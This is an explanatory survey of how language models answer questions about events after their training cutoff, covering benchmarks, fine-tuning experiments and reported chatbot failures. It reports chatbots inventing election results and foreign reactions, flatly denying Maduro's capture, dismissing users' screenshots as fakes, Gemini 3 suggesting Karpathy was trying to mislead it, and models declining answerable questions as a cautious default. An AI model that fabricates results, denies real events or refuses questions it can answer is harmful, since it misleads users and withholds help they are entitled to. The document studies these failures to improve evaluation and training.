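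A more basic difference is that the right answer to whether a scheduled event has happened depends on the date, while for an invented event it is always "no". The direct question doesn't assume there is a winner, but a model that can't check the date still can't answer it with a plain yes or no.

A model may also answer "no" correctly just because it tends to answer "no". *Navigating Tomorrow* (Nako and Jatowt, 2025) tested models with yes-or-no questions about more than 5,000 real and invented news events. It compared two wordings, "Will the following event happen?" and "Is it likely that the following event will occur?" Each question included a date. For real events after the models' cutoffs, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for 6% with the first wording and 4% with the second. The smaller Llama 2 model answered yes for about 72% and 71%.

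Changing the wording made little difference here. It raised the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy on events after the cutoff from 62% to 64%, and lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 45.2% to 44.5%. Both wordings are about the future and neither implies that the event has happened, so this isn't evidence against the effect of presupposition. The results do show that a yes-or-no test can be misleading, because GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored very well on a set containing only events that never took place. Nako and Jatowt suspect that safety training led some models to say "no" as the cautious choice.

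These are old models, but the same check is useful for any model. A fair comparison would ask a model "Who won?", "Who will win?" and "Has it been held?" about the same set of finished and future tournaments. If it answers "no" as readily for the 2022 World Cup as for the 2030 one, its "no" is very little evidence that it can tell them apart. If it names a winner for 2030 when asked "Who won?" but correctly answers that the tournament hasn't been held when asked directly, it has the knowledge it needs and the wording of the first question is causing the error. Each question should be asked in a separate conversation, because answering one would influence the next.

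### Models that know the result but are told an earlier date

In the reverse situation, a model trained in late 2026 has read that Spain won the final, but a user tells it to assume that today is 15 January 2026. The model should answer as if the final had not been played. Researchers need models to do this when they test forecasting methods on past events, or simulate how people acted before they knew an outcome. Using facts from after the stated date is called temporal leakage.

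In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their four tasks uses about 300 events from 2007 to 2022 that people could not have predicted. They give the model a date one week, one month or one year before the event and ask exactly when the event happened.

The researchers first ask for the date of the event without any pretence about the present. If the model doesn't know it, they leave that question out, because a model can't leak what it has never learned. The leakage rate is then:

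leakage rate = questions where the model gives the true date despite the earlier "today" ÷ questions where it knows the true date

In a hypothetical example, a model might know the dates of 200 out of 300 events and give 50 of those dates when it should not. Its leakage rate would be 50 out of 200, or 25%. Dividing by all 300 events would give 17%, which would understate leakage in a model that knows few of the dates.

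The main strength of ExAnte's design is that it rules out missing knowledge as the cause of a model's errors. A model with a 2025 cutoff that names a winner for 2026 may be guessing because it lacks the result. In ExAnte, the model has the result but is given an earlier date and must not use information from after it. Liu and colleagues report that leakage, the use of this later information, persisted in all the models and with all five ways of prompting them, including an explicit instruction not to use later information and a step in which the model checked its own answer.

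Leakage was also more common when the stated date was closer to the event. This may be because a date a week before the event usually falls in the same year and often the same month, so the prompt contains much of the answer. If the pattern also holds for scheduled events, treating a final as unplayed would be hardest for a model in the last few days before it, when many people ask about it.

The wording of the questions makes the results hard to interpret. In one published example, the model must assume that today is 28 January 2012 and say when the cruise ship Costa Concordia "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". The stated date places the accident in the future, but the question says it has happened and gives the number of deaths. A model that gives the date may have failed to hold back what it knows, or it may have accepted the question's premise. Asking "Has a cruise ship run aground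 off Italy this year?" under the same stated date would help distinguish these explanations.

That example also appears to contain an error. The Costa Concordia ran aground on 13 January 2012, two weeks before the example's "today", so a model that gave the date of the accident would not have leaked knowledge of the future.

Unpredictable events raise a further difficulty because "not yet" implies that the event is expected. Someone in 2011 who was asked about a future shipwreck had no reason to expect it, and would naturally have replied "I know of no such accident". "Not yet" was a good answer about the World Cup final in January 2026 because people knew the match was coming. ExAnte therefore tests whether a model can set aside its knowledge of a surprise, which may be harder than recognising from a calendar that a match is still to come.

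The other tasks show why the choice of question matters. In one, the model must assume that today is 1 September 2022 and give Meta's share price a year later. An answer within 3% of the real price counts as leakage if the model has learned that price. A lucky forecast could also be that close, but this should be rare. Correct guesses would be a much bigger problem with football. A model told that it is January 2026 might pick Spain because it has learned the result of the final or because Spain was a sensible choice, and a single answer wouldn't show which.

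In another task, the model must list facts about a subject, such as Apple, using only information from before a given date. A fact counts as leaked if it is missing from the Wikipedia article of that time but present in the latest version. This rule catches facts about later events, but also older facts that editors can add later. For example, if the given date is before 2020, a detail about Apple's early years that editors first added in 2020 would count as leaked.

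### How the tests would mark "not yet"

A model might answer a past-tense question by stating a result, saying that it doesn't know, or saying that the event hasn't happened yet. The tests would grade these replies very differently. The table follows their published grading instructions, and the entries with "probably" are inferences from them.

| Test | States a result | "I don't know" | "It hasn't happened yet" |
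|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ, future questions | Wrong | Right | Right if it resembles a listed phrase |
| AbstentionBench, false premise | Wrong | Right | Right |
| AbstentionBench, stale | Wrong unless it adds a warning | Right | Probably right, even if false |
| TiEBe | Right if it matches the record | Wrong | Wrong |
| PhantomBench | Wrong | Right | Probably right, even though no such event exists |
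| ExAnte, event dates | Leakage if the date is correct | No leakage | No leakage |

The entry for stale questions is most relevant to the opposite error, in which a model insists that something hasn't happened when it has. AbstentionBench uses a small language model as its judge and instructs it to ignore accuracy when deciding whether a reply is an abstention. Pointing out a problem with the question counts as abstaining. If a model were asked in September 2026 who won the World Cup and replied that the tournament hadn't happened yet, the judge would probably count the reply as an abstention. A model could therefore achieve high recall while confidently denying recent events.

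PhantomBench has a similar gap. Its definition of abstention includes replies that treat the invented thing as real but decline to give the requested detail. "The Polish Amarante municipal election has not taken place yet" would probably count as an abstention, although it treats an imaginary election as an upcoming one. In a later analysis, Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into finer groups, including one for replies that assume the thing exists. Similar sorting would be useful for pending events, with "not yet" and "I have no record" in separate groups.

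ExAnte describes any reply other than abstaining as a violation, but its scoring rule counts a leak only when the date is correct. A model that gave a false date for the shipwreck would pass, even though it treated a future event as past. The leakage rate therefore misses invented results.

TiEBe is the only one of these tests that would reliably penalise a false "not yet", but it would penalise an honest "I have no record" just as much. Adding events that had not happened when the researchers ran the test would change this, because "not yet" would then be right for some questions and wrong for others. The researchers would have to record the date of every run, update the answers as the events took place, and include the current date in some of the prompts.

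## Fine-tuning experiments: teaching a model to decline or to answer

Fine-tuning experiments are better suited than tests on finished models to finding which part of training makes a model decline to answer, because researchers choose the training examples and compare the model's replies before and after. Tests on finished models can show how often they decline, but can't trace this to a particular part of training.

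SFT raises the probability of the answer given for each training question, whether or not the model learned that answer in pretraining. Suppose a developer takes a model with a 2025 cutoff and adds the example "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" with the answer "Spain". The model did not learn this result in pretraining. It may memorise this fact, but many such examples also teach it, more generally, to name a winner when it has no record of one.

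The opposite mistake is to train the same model to reply "I don't know" to "Who won the 2022 World Cup?" Argentina's win is in the model's training data, so the example trains it to decline a question it can answer. Enough of these examples lead to over-abstention.

| | Training answer states the fact | Training answer is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model already has the fact | Learns to use what it has | Learns to decline too often |
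| Model lacks the fact | Learns to assert things it has no record of | Learns to decline when it should |

The same fine-tuning example can therefore help one model and harm another, depending on when their pretraining text ends. Training on the answer "Spain" is safe for a model whose text runs to late 2026, but it teaches a model with an earlier cutoff to guess.

### From "I am unsure" to an explanation

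*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, first tested the model on each training question to see whether it already knew the answer. The researchers then trained the model to add "I am sure" on the questions it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" on the rest.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way they were fine-tuned to answer unfamiliar examples. A model tends to make up a confident answer if those examples had confident answers, and to respond "I don't know" if they were labelled that way. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned to answer many unfamiliar examples with "it hasn't happened yet" might give that answer about obscure past events.

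Later work tried to teach models the reason for declining. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used four classes of unanswerable question: incomplete, ambiguous, incorrect and "futuristic". For each class, they wrote five pairs of example questions, one answerable and the other an unanswerable version of it. A model followed these examples to turn thousands of ordinary questions into unanswerable ones and, given the class, explained why each had no answer. It discarded rewrites too close to the original, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rest. Two models with 7 billion weights became better at detecting all four classes, and generally did better than with R-Tuning.

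Explaining that an event lies in the future is much closer to saying "not yet" than saying "I am unsure" is. But the "futuristic" label doesn't include a date when it stops applying. "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" fit the label in January 2026 but not by September, and a model that had learned the label would keep explaining that the event was in the future.

### Invented events from the 2030s

Real news is hard to use in these experiments because newer models may already have been trained on it. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented 41 events dated 2030 to 2035, so no model could have learned the outcomes in pretraining. The events include the 2034 World Cup, a British general election and a typhoon that causes floods. Language models drafted the details, and human reviewers checked them and edited about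 35% of the people, places and other items involved.

Zheng and colleagues first tested systems that search for relevant facts and add them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. With these systems, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.09% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 72.53%. They describe this as excessive abstention even when the relevant facts were present. But they also report that the systems often failed to find the relevant facts, and a model with no facts about a 2034 tournament should decline to answer questions about it. The 72.53% therefore probably includes some appropriate refusals as well as excessive ones.

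With a simpler method that put 32 facts in the prompt, the same model answered 64% of all questions correctly, and 96% of those that needed only one fact. So Llama doesn't generally refuse to discuss the 2030s. Over-abstention is more plausible for questions about an event's consequences, which require some inference. Models still declined 44% of these when the prompt included facts.

### Rewarding and penalising the same reply

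Zheng and colleagues then developed a training method called Synapse, which has three steps:

1. The model continues pretraining on invented news articles about the events, each about 1,000 words long.
2. It goes through preference training on pairs of replies to questions about these events and others.
3. It goes through further preference training on general tasks, to limit the damage to its other abilities.

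The pairs in the second step treat declining differently depending on what the model has been taught:

| Question is about | Preferred reply | Other reply |
|---|---|---|
| An event in the articles | Reasoning that leads to the right answer | An outdated answer, an invented answer or a refusal |
| An event not in the articles, or a detail they don't give | A refusal | A confident invented answer |

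For each pair, the model's loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

*w* is the preferred reply and *l* is the other. π is the probability that the model gives a reply, and π₀ is that probability before this step. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the difference counts, and was 0.1. The loss starts at about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.63. A small extra term also rewards the model for producing the preferred reply.

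"I have no record of that" is the preferred reply in some pairs and the rejected reply in others, so always declining would raise the loss on many of them. To do well on both kinds, the model has to use some difference between the questions, ideally whether it has learned about the event.

The table shows the results after training on 542 facts. The last three columns come from a separate set of 258 questions that the model should decline.

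| Model | Right answers, facts in prompt | Right answers, Synapse | Declined, before training | Declined, steps 1–2 | Declined, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 74% | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 65% | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 79% | 67% | 72% | 75% |

Accuracy rose in all three models, but the effect on declining was mixed. After the first two steps, Llama and Olmo declined fewer unanswerable questions than before, although declining was the rewarded response for 40% of the event pairs. The general training restored the tendency to decline in Llama but not in Olmo, which ended up answering 34% of the unanswerable questions, up from 23% at the start.

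Smaller experiments on Llama, with 150 facts, help explain the drop. Before fine-tuning, the model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions. After fine-tuning on the news articles alone, it declined 1.4%, apparently one question out of 70. The articles describe events confidently and contain no examples of declining. This result is good evidence that learning new facts from ordinary text can undo a model's earlier training to decline, even on questions about other events.

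When Zheng and colleagues raised the share of examples of declining among the event pairs from 10% to 50%, the model declined unanswerable questions nearly 53% more often and its accuracy fell by 6.2%. That seems a reasonable tradeoff. The order of training mattered at least as much. When they alternated between event pairs and general pairs at every step, the model got 90% of answerable questions right but declined only 3% of unanswerable ones. When they used longer blocks of each kind, it got 78% of answerable questions right and declined 83% of unanswerable ones.

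These figures don't show how much over-abstention remains after Synapse. Zheng and colleagues say the trained models still declined some questions about events they had been taught, but don't give a rate. A wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal both lower accuracy, although a developer would need to fix them differently.

The wording of the preferred refusals depends on the question. For a question about a detail that the articles don't give, the reply acknowledges the event and says that the model lacks that detail. For an event from 2030 to 2035 that isn't in the articles, the reply says that the model has no record of it. For an event dated 2036 or later, the reply says that it falls after a knowledge cutoff of December 2035. None of these replies says that the event hasn't happened yet. Some pairs penalise the opposite error, a false denial in which the model reasons that a disaster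 from the articles never took place, but they counter this error only for events the model has been taught.

### Why the date has to be part of the lesson

The Synapse questions often include the date of the event, but they don't say when the user is asking. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), Ding, Wu and colleagues focus on that date. They write the problem as:

Valid(*y* | *x*, *t*) ≠ Valid(*y* | *x*)

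Whether an answer is acceptable depends on the date that the model must treat as the present. Ding and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning can't teach this dependence, because it trains a model to imitate an answer without requiring it to check the answer against the date.

The fine-tuning experiments tested the idea on two tasks from ExAnte. The model is asked for the exact date of a surprise event in one task and for a list of facts about a subject in the other. In these experiments, the event was 1, 14 or 30 days away.

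Models showed less temporal leakage when the prompt said "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when it said "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and less when the instruction came before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues treat the two wordings as logically equivalent and conclude that models react to surface phrasing. But part of the difference could come from clearer instructions, since the first wording explicitly forbids later facts and the second only implies that restriction.

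Recent commercial models also leaked the forbidden date, especially when the event was near. GPT-5.4 did so in 7% of cases 30 days before the event and in 50% one day before. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 5% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview varied much less, at 41% and 44%.

### Training a model to criticise answers

Ding and colleagues trained a model to criticise answers instead of training it on good answers. The model received a question, a date and a candidate answer, and learned to write a short critique ending in "right" or "wrong". GPT-5.4 wrote the training critiques. In testing, the model answered questions without writing a critique first.

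One training example is a request for facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020. The critique accepts the claim that the opening ceremony "was planned for" 24 July 2020. It rejects the claim that the torch relay "began" on 26 March, because on 1 January the relay was still only planned. The claim would still have been wrong in April, because the organisers had postponed the Games.

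The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights:

| Model and training | Leaked dates | Leaked facts in lists | Accurate facts in lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| 7B, SFT on answers | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| 7B, critique training | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| 14B, no extra training | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
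| 14B, SFT on answers | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| 14B, critique training | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

The overall reductions in leakage, 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger one, are averages across the two tasks. For the smaller model, leakage fell by 76 points on dates and by less than 8 on lists. For the larger model, it fell by 64 points on dates and by just under 12 on lists.

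The results for dates are much weaker evidence than they look. In every question, the stated date comes before the event, so a model could get a leakage rate of zero by always replying "I don't know", which the prompts offer as an option. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid leakage by refusing to answer, but they check for this only on the lists. To measure how often the model declines when it should answer, they would also need to ask about events that had already happened by the stated date.

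The lists give better evidence, because the model still has to write five facts and its accuracy rose as leakage fell. The critiques also had to be about time. When the critiques checked only whether each fact was true, the smaller model leaked 22% of facts, about as many as with no extra training.

The results leave open whether imitation can teach "not yet". The SFT model also received the date, and SFT more than halved the leakage of dates in both models. In principle, it could learn to answer differently on different dates if its examples included the same question before and after the event, but these examples all came before it. The SFT training answers may also have been flawed, since GPT-5.4 wrote them and itself leaked 22% of the dates.

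The list task also shows that saying "not yet" can reveal knowledge of the future. When told that it was January 2011, one version of Qwen wrote that the actress Emma Watson "had not yet become a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador". She became one in 2014, and nobody in 2011 would have thought to mention it.

### Scoring a model for replying "No Answer"

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several replies to a question, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely, so no example answer is needed. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with SFT on TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long passage, and some questions have no correct answer. For example, when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named a husband, but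 the correct reply was "No Answer".

The rule gives the model 1 point for correctly replying "No Answer". If the question has an answer, the model can get up to 2 points: 1 for an exact match and up to 1 more for sharing words with the correct answer. It scores 0 for declining a question that has an answer or answering one that has none. The model also gets half a point for using the right format.

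The best strategy therefore depends on *u*, the share of questions that have no answer, and *c*, the chance that the model's answer is exactly right when there is one. If we ignore partial matches and the format point, a model that always answers scores 2*c*(1 − *u*) on average, and one that always declines scores *u*. In the easier half of TimeQA, *u* was 12.4%, so always answering scores higher if *c* is above about 7%. If *u* were 50%, *c* would have to be above 50%.

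This fits what Zhou and colleagues observed. With the original mix, the model rarely declined. When they raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, it declined every question. A model that could tell the two kinds of question apart would score better than one using either strategy, but this one apparently learned the easier habit of treating them alike.

The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

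| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no extra training | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, worked examples then RL | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini, no extra training | 44.1% | 37.1% |

RL did far better than SFT on this measure, and the small model overtook GPT-4o. But exact-match scores overstate the harm from SFT, because the model's answers shared more words with the correct ones than before training. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, which failed unless the model had first learned from examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o1 (up to 2,119 of them). The SFT model had learned from answers alone.

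The results for declining were less clear. SFT made the model overconfident, so it declined fewer answerable questions but also fewer unanswerable ones. On the easier questions, RL raised the rate of correct refusals by 20% over SFT. On the harder questions, RL did worse, and the model answered many that it should have declined.

The training also transferred poorly. The next table shows how models trained on the easier TimeQA questions did on SQuAD 2.0, where a passage may lack the answer. The test included 1,531 unanswerable questions.

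| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, no extra training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, worked examples then RL | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 1,062 | 330 |

RL nearly eliminated over-abstention here, but only because the model almost stopped declining. SFT made the 7B model decline 869 more unanswerable questions and 311 more answerable ones, but it made the 1.5B model decline fewer of both. In every row where one figure changed, the other changed in the same direction, which suggests that training mostly changed how readily the models declined.

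### One final, three kinds of training

Suppose a developer uses each method to prepare a model for questions about the 2026 World Cup final. A user then says that today is 15 January 2026 and asks who won. The best reply is that the final is due on 19 July, so nobody has won yet. The table applies each method's rules to that final, which wasn't in any of the experiments.

| Training | Reply it would favour | How it would treat "not yet" |
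|---|---|---|
| Synapse, final not in the articles | I have no record of it, or it falls after my cutoff | Not among the preferred replies |
| Synapse, final in the articles | Spain | Probably as a false denial |
| Critiques of event dates | I don't know | Not among the replies the prompt asks for |
| Critiques of lists of facts | The final is scheduled for 19 July 2026 | Acceptable |
| RL on TimeQA | No Answer | 0 points, the same as naming a team |

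Synapse's pairs don't include the date on which the question is asked, so they would teach a model to answer "Spain" even when a user asks in January. The models in the experiment learned an invented result for the 2034 World Cup, and the training would favour giving that result as the answer today.

The critiques of event dates have a different problem, because their rules reject any specific future date. That makes sense for a shipwreck, but the rules would also reject "19 July 2026" as the date of the World Cup final, although FIFA had published it long before. Ding and colleagues avoided this conflict by using only events nobody could have predicted.

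The critiques of lists come closest to teaching "not yet", because they separate what organisers have planned from what has happened. But they teach a model to judge claims about a subject, and the researchers didn't test whether it would then reject the assumption in "Who won?" that the event has already happened.

A more direct approach would be to train on the same questions with different dates in the prompt. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, four examples might be:

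| Date in the prompt | Question | Training answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | Who won the 2026 World Cup? | Nobody yet. The final is due on 19 July. |
| 15 September 2026 | Who won the 2026 World Cup? | The final should be over, but I have no record of the result. |
| None | Who won the 2026 World Cup? | The final was due on 19 July 2026. I have no record of the result. |
| 15 January 2026 | Who won the 2022 World Cup? | Argentina. |

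The developer would need many events like this one, and would have to check that the model had learned when each was due. Otherwise the examples would teach it to invent dates, just as training it to answer "Spain" teaches it to invent winners. The test should use different events and include many that ended before the cutoff, so that a model couldn't do well by declining everything or always replying "not yet".

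## What deployed chatbots have done, and what developers tell them

The company that runs a chatbot adds a system prompt to the trained model, and usually a web search tool and software that decides when to search. An outsider who gets a wrong reply can't tell whether the model or one of these additions caused it, so the evidence is weaker than in a fine-tuning experiment. But news reports and users' posts show that, in real use, chatbots have named the winner of an election before the vote and denied a president's capture after news organisations reported it.

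### An election result before the vote

The GDELT Project, a group that monitors news coverage around the world, described an early case in its post *The Predictability Of Global Events* (2023). Turkey held the run-off of its presidential election on Sunday 28 May 2023. Nearly a day before polls opened, the group asked several commercial models "Who won the 2023 presidential election in Turkey?" The post doesn't name the models.

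Most of the chatbots declined to answer or only gave links to recent news. One replied only "Recep Tayyip Erdoğan" every time. Erdoğan was already president, so this could have been a guess about the run-off or an old answer from an earlier election.

Another system gave three different replies to the same question:

1. Erdoğan had won the run-off with 52.5% of the vote.
2. The run-off would probably be close, and it was too early to say who would win.
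3. Erdoğan had won with 53.4%. Some countries had congratulated him and others had expressed concern.

The second reply was right. The third invented foreign reactions as well as a result.

Erdoğan did win, with 52.14% according to the GDELT Project, so the two invented figures were only 0.36 and 1.26 percentage points too high. The post attributes their closeness to his results in 2014 (51.79%) and 2018 (52.59%), which the model could have extended to 2023. The first-round results explain it equally well. According to the system's output, Erdoğan received 49.5% in that round and his main rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, received 44.89%. If only those votes counted, Erdoğan's share would be 52.4%. Either way, a close guess was fairly easy to make. A grader who marked the replies a week later would have given the first one credit for the right winner, although nothing justified that reply at the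 time.

The system evidently had recent news as well as stored knowledge, because the first round had taken place only 13 days earlier. It also had the run-off date, which appears in all three replies. Articles from that week would have described the run-off as still to come, yet two of the three replies put it in the past. The post doesn't say whether the system also received the current date. If it didn't, it couldn't have reliably determined that 28 May was still in the future, and the past tense of "Who won?" would have suggested that the vote had already happened.

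The refusals are also hard to interpret. The GDELT Project attributes them to guardrails, rules that stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, in this case those about future political events. But a chatbot that refused every question about elections would also have declined this one, even after the votes were counted. The group could have checked for this by asking who won in 2018, but its post doesn't mention doing so.

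### Denials after Maduro's capture

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that U.S. forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro (EBU Spotlight, *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, 2026). Brian Barrett, an editor at *Wired*, asked chatbots about the capture that day. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes two of the replies in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (2026).

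ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation could cause such confusion. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus reported that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Other users had the same experience with ChatGPT. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report, describes how ChatGPT denied the events for most of the day. When users sent screenshots of the news, the replies dismissed them as fakes or rumours. About 24 hours after the attack, chatbots had begun to describe it correctly.

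Some doubt about the screenshots was reasonable. EBU Spotlight found that many pictures of Maduro in custody were forgeries, and used a watermark detector to trace some of them to Google's AI tools. But a doubtful picture only justifies a reply such as "I can't confirm this", since it is not evidence that Maduro was still free.

Perplexity's reply falsely stated that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) calls the reply technically accurate because it gave "late 2025" as the date of its information. This is too generous, because the date applied only to the statement that Maduro was president, and the denial of an invasion had no date. It would have been true to say "I have no record of an invasion."

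The article comes from the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model within two days, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search, not in old training data.

Another test suggests that the same product can answer correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another. In an article last updated on 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed the capture and cited sources, while ChatGPT treated the reports as speculation. Yet Perplexity gave *Wired* a wrong answer, and ChatGPT did well in the Tow Center's test. In the cases where the reports explain how a chatbot reached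 a correct answer, it had drawn on current web pages.

The Tow Center's retest doesn't rule out other explanations. There was much more coverage to find by 5 January, and OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT without retraining the model. Marcus got correct answers a couple of hours after he first heard of the problem, and supposed that OpenAI had already patched it. Republic World's result is inconsistent with a patch that reached every user.

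A missed search explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the event. Without the news, it could have replied that it had no record of any capture.

The denials may have continued for some users. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on a personal blog, reports that after some argument ChatGPT accepted that Sanae Takaichi had become Japan's leader, but still did not accept that Maduro had fallen. The post includes Claude's suggestion that ChatGPT's training data might cover some recent subjects more than others. This is possible, but Claude has no inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

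### Replies that get the year wrong

Models have made a similar error about the date itself. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. It kept replying that the year was 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports that it dismissed his attempts to prove otherwise and suggested he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) says that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could look up the date, it accepted that the year was 2025 and apologised.

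The previous version had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024 (2025)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user found that the model's reasoning had attributed a 2025 date to a faulty computer clock. Another post, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues (2025)*, quotes the model's comments on a document. The comments correctly give the current date as 3 April 2025, but recommend rewriting events from January and March 2025 as "future possibilities".

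A user may not notice when a model treats real news as fiction. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated (2025)*, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a factual newsletter about recent AI news. The summary of the model's reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and the model then continued editing. One possible cause is that training text mentioning a year after the model's cutoff is often a forecast or a story, so a real report from that year could resemble fiction.

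By January 2026, chatbots often gave the current year correctly, but the rest of the reply could still be wrong. Futurism (2026) asked several systems whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, answered that the current year was 2026 and that 2027 was two years away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", gave the date as 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT made and corrected the same mistake. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

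These replies contain the correct year, so a missing date can't explain them. The first word may have followed a pattern learned in training, and the date may have had an effect only after the model wrote it out. Similarly, a date in the system prompt often had little effect on the tense that small models used. But the "No" could also have been an arithmetic error.

### How preventing one error can cause the other

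A model that isn't told the date might learn to answer "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" by saying that nobody has won it yet. It would then avoid inventing a winner in January 2026, but it would also deny the real result in September.

How much harm this does depends on how many of the assumed events have happened. Suppose 100 users each ask about a different event after a model's cutoff, and 90 of those events have happened. A model that always accepts that the event happened will be wrong about whether it did in 10 cases, while one that always denies it will be wrong in 90.

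A test built from invented names, such as PhantomBench, has the opposite mix. A developer who relied on it could make false denials more common without seeing the change in the scores.

Rules against spreading hoaxes could have the same effect. Levante-EMV reports, without giving a source, that OpenAI's programmers have set rules that cast doubt on sensitive claims, especially political ones, and suggests that these rules contributed to the Maduro denials. Training a model to resist users who try to trick it might explain why Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. Both explanations are plausible, but neither report tested them.

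A developer who wants fewer false denials could train a model to trust what users say about recent events. That model would have accepted that Maduro had been captured, but would also be more likely to accept a false claim that someone had already won an election.

A reply of "I have no record of that" avoids both errors, but training a model to give it more often risks over-abstention.

### Why these reports can't give a rate

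The published cases can't show how common these errors are, because people write about striking mistakes and hardly anyone publishes a correct reply about the date. The Turkish test reports every reply from one system, but three replies are far too few to estimate the error rate with any precision. If each reply was an independent draw, two wrong replies out of three are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

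It is also hard to know what people were testing. The Tow Center gives September 2024 as the cutoff of the ChatGPT version that *Wired* used. Levante-EMV gives June 2024 for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's own page lists August 2025. All three dates come before the capture, so the difference doesn't affect whether the model could have learned of it in training. But it means the reports may describe different models, and they seldom specify the system prompt or whether the chatbot ran a search.

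To measure a rate, researchers would need to ask each product the same questions many times a day, before and after scheduled events, including some that never happen. They would also need to record whether each reply involved a search. This wouldn't be enough to find the cause, because a denial looks the same whether it comes from a rule about hoaxes or from training on false premises. The developer could check by removing the rule and asking again, but outsiders usually can't.

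### Dates and cutoffs in system prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model today's date and when its knowledge ends. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps do this with a prompt at the start of every conversation. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, so those companies would have to supply the date themselves.

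Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows how this works for an older model. The version dated 9 November 2026 contains a slot for the current date and time, and gives the end of January 2025 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. It also instructs the model to:

- answer as a highly informed person from January 2025 would if they were talking to someone from today's date;
- give its most recent information about current events, and add that things may have changed;
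- suggest turning on web search;
- avoid agreeing with or denying claims about things that happened after the cutoff.

The first instruction suits the World Cup question well, because such a person would realise that the tournament should be over but would not know who had won.

The last instruction addresses the kind of denial that ChatGPT gave about Maduro. A model that followed it would reply that it couldn't confirm the capture. But the instruction can also keep a model from correcting a user who says that a future event has already happened. If a user claimed on 15 January 2026 that Spain had won the 2026 World Cup, the date alone would show that this was false, but a model that avoided denying any claim about events after its cutoff wouldn't say so.

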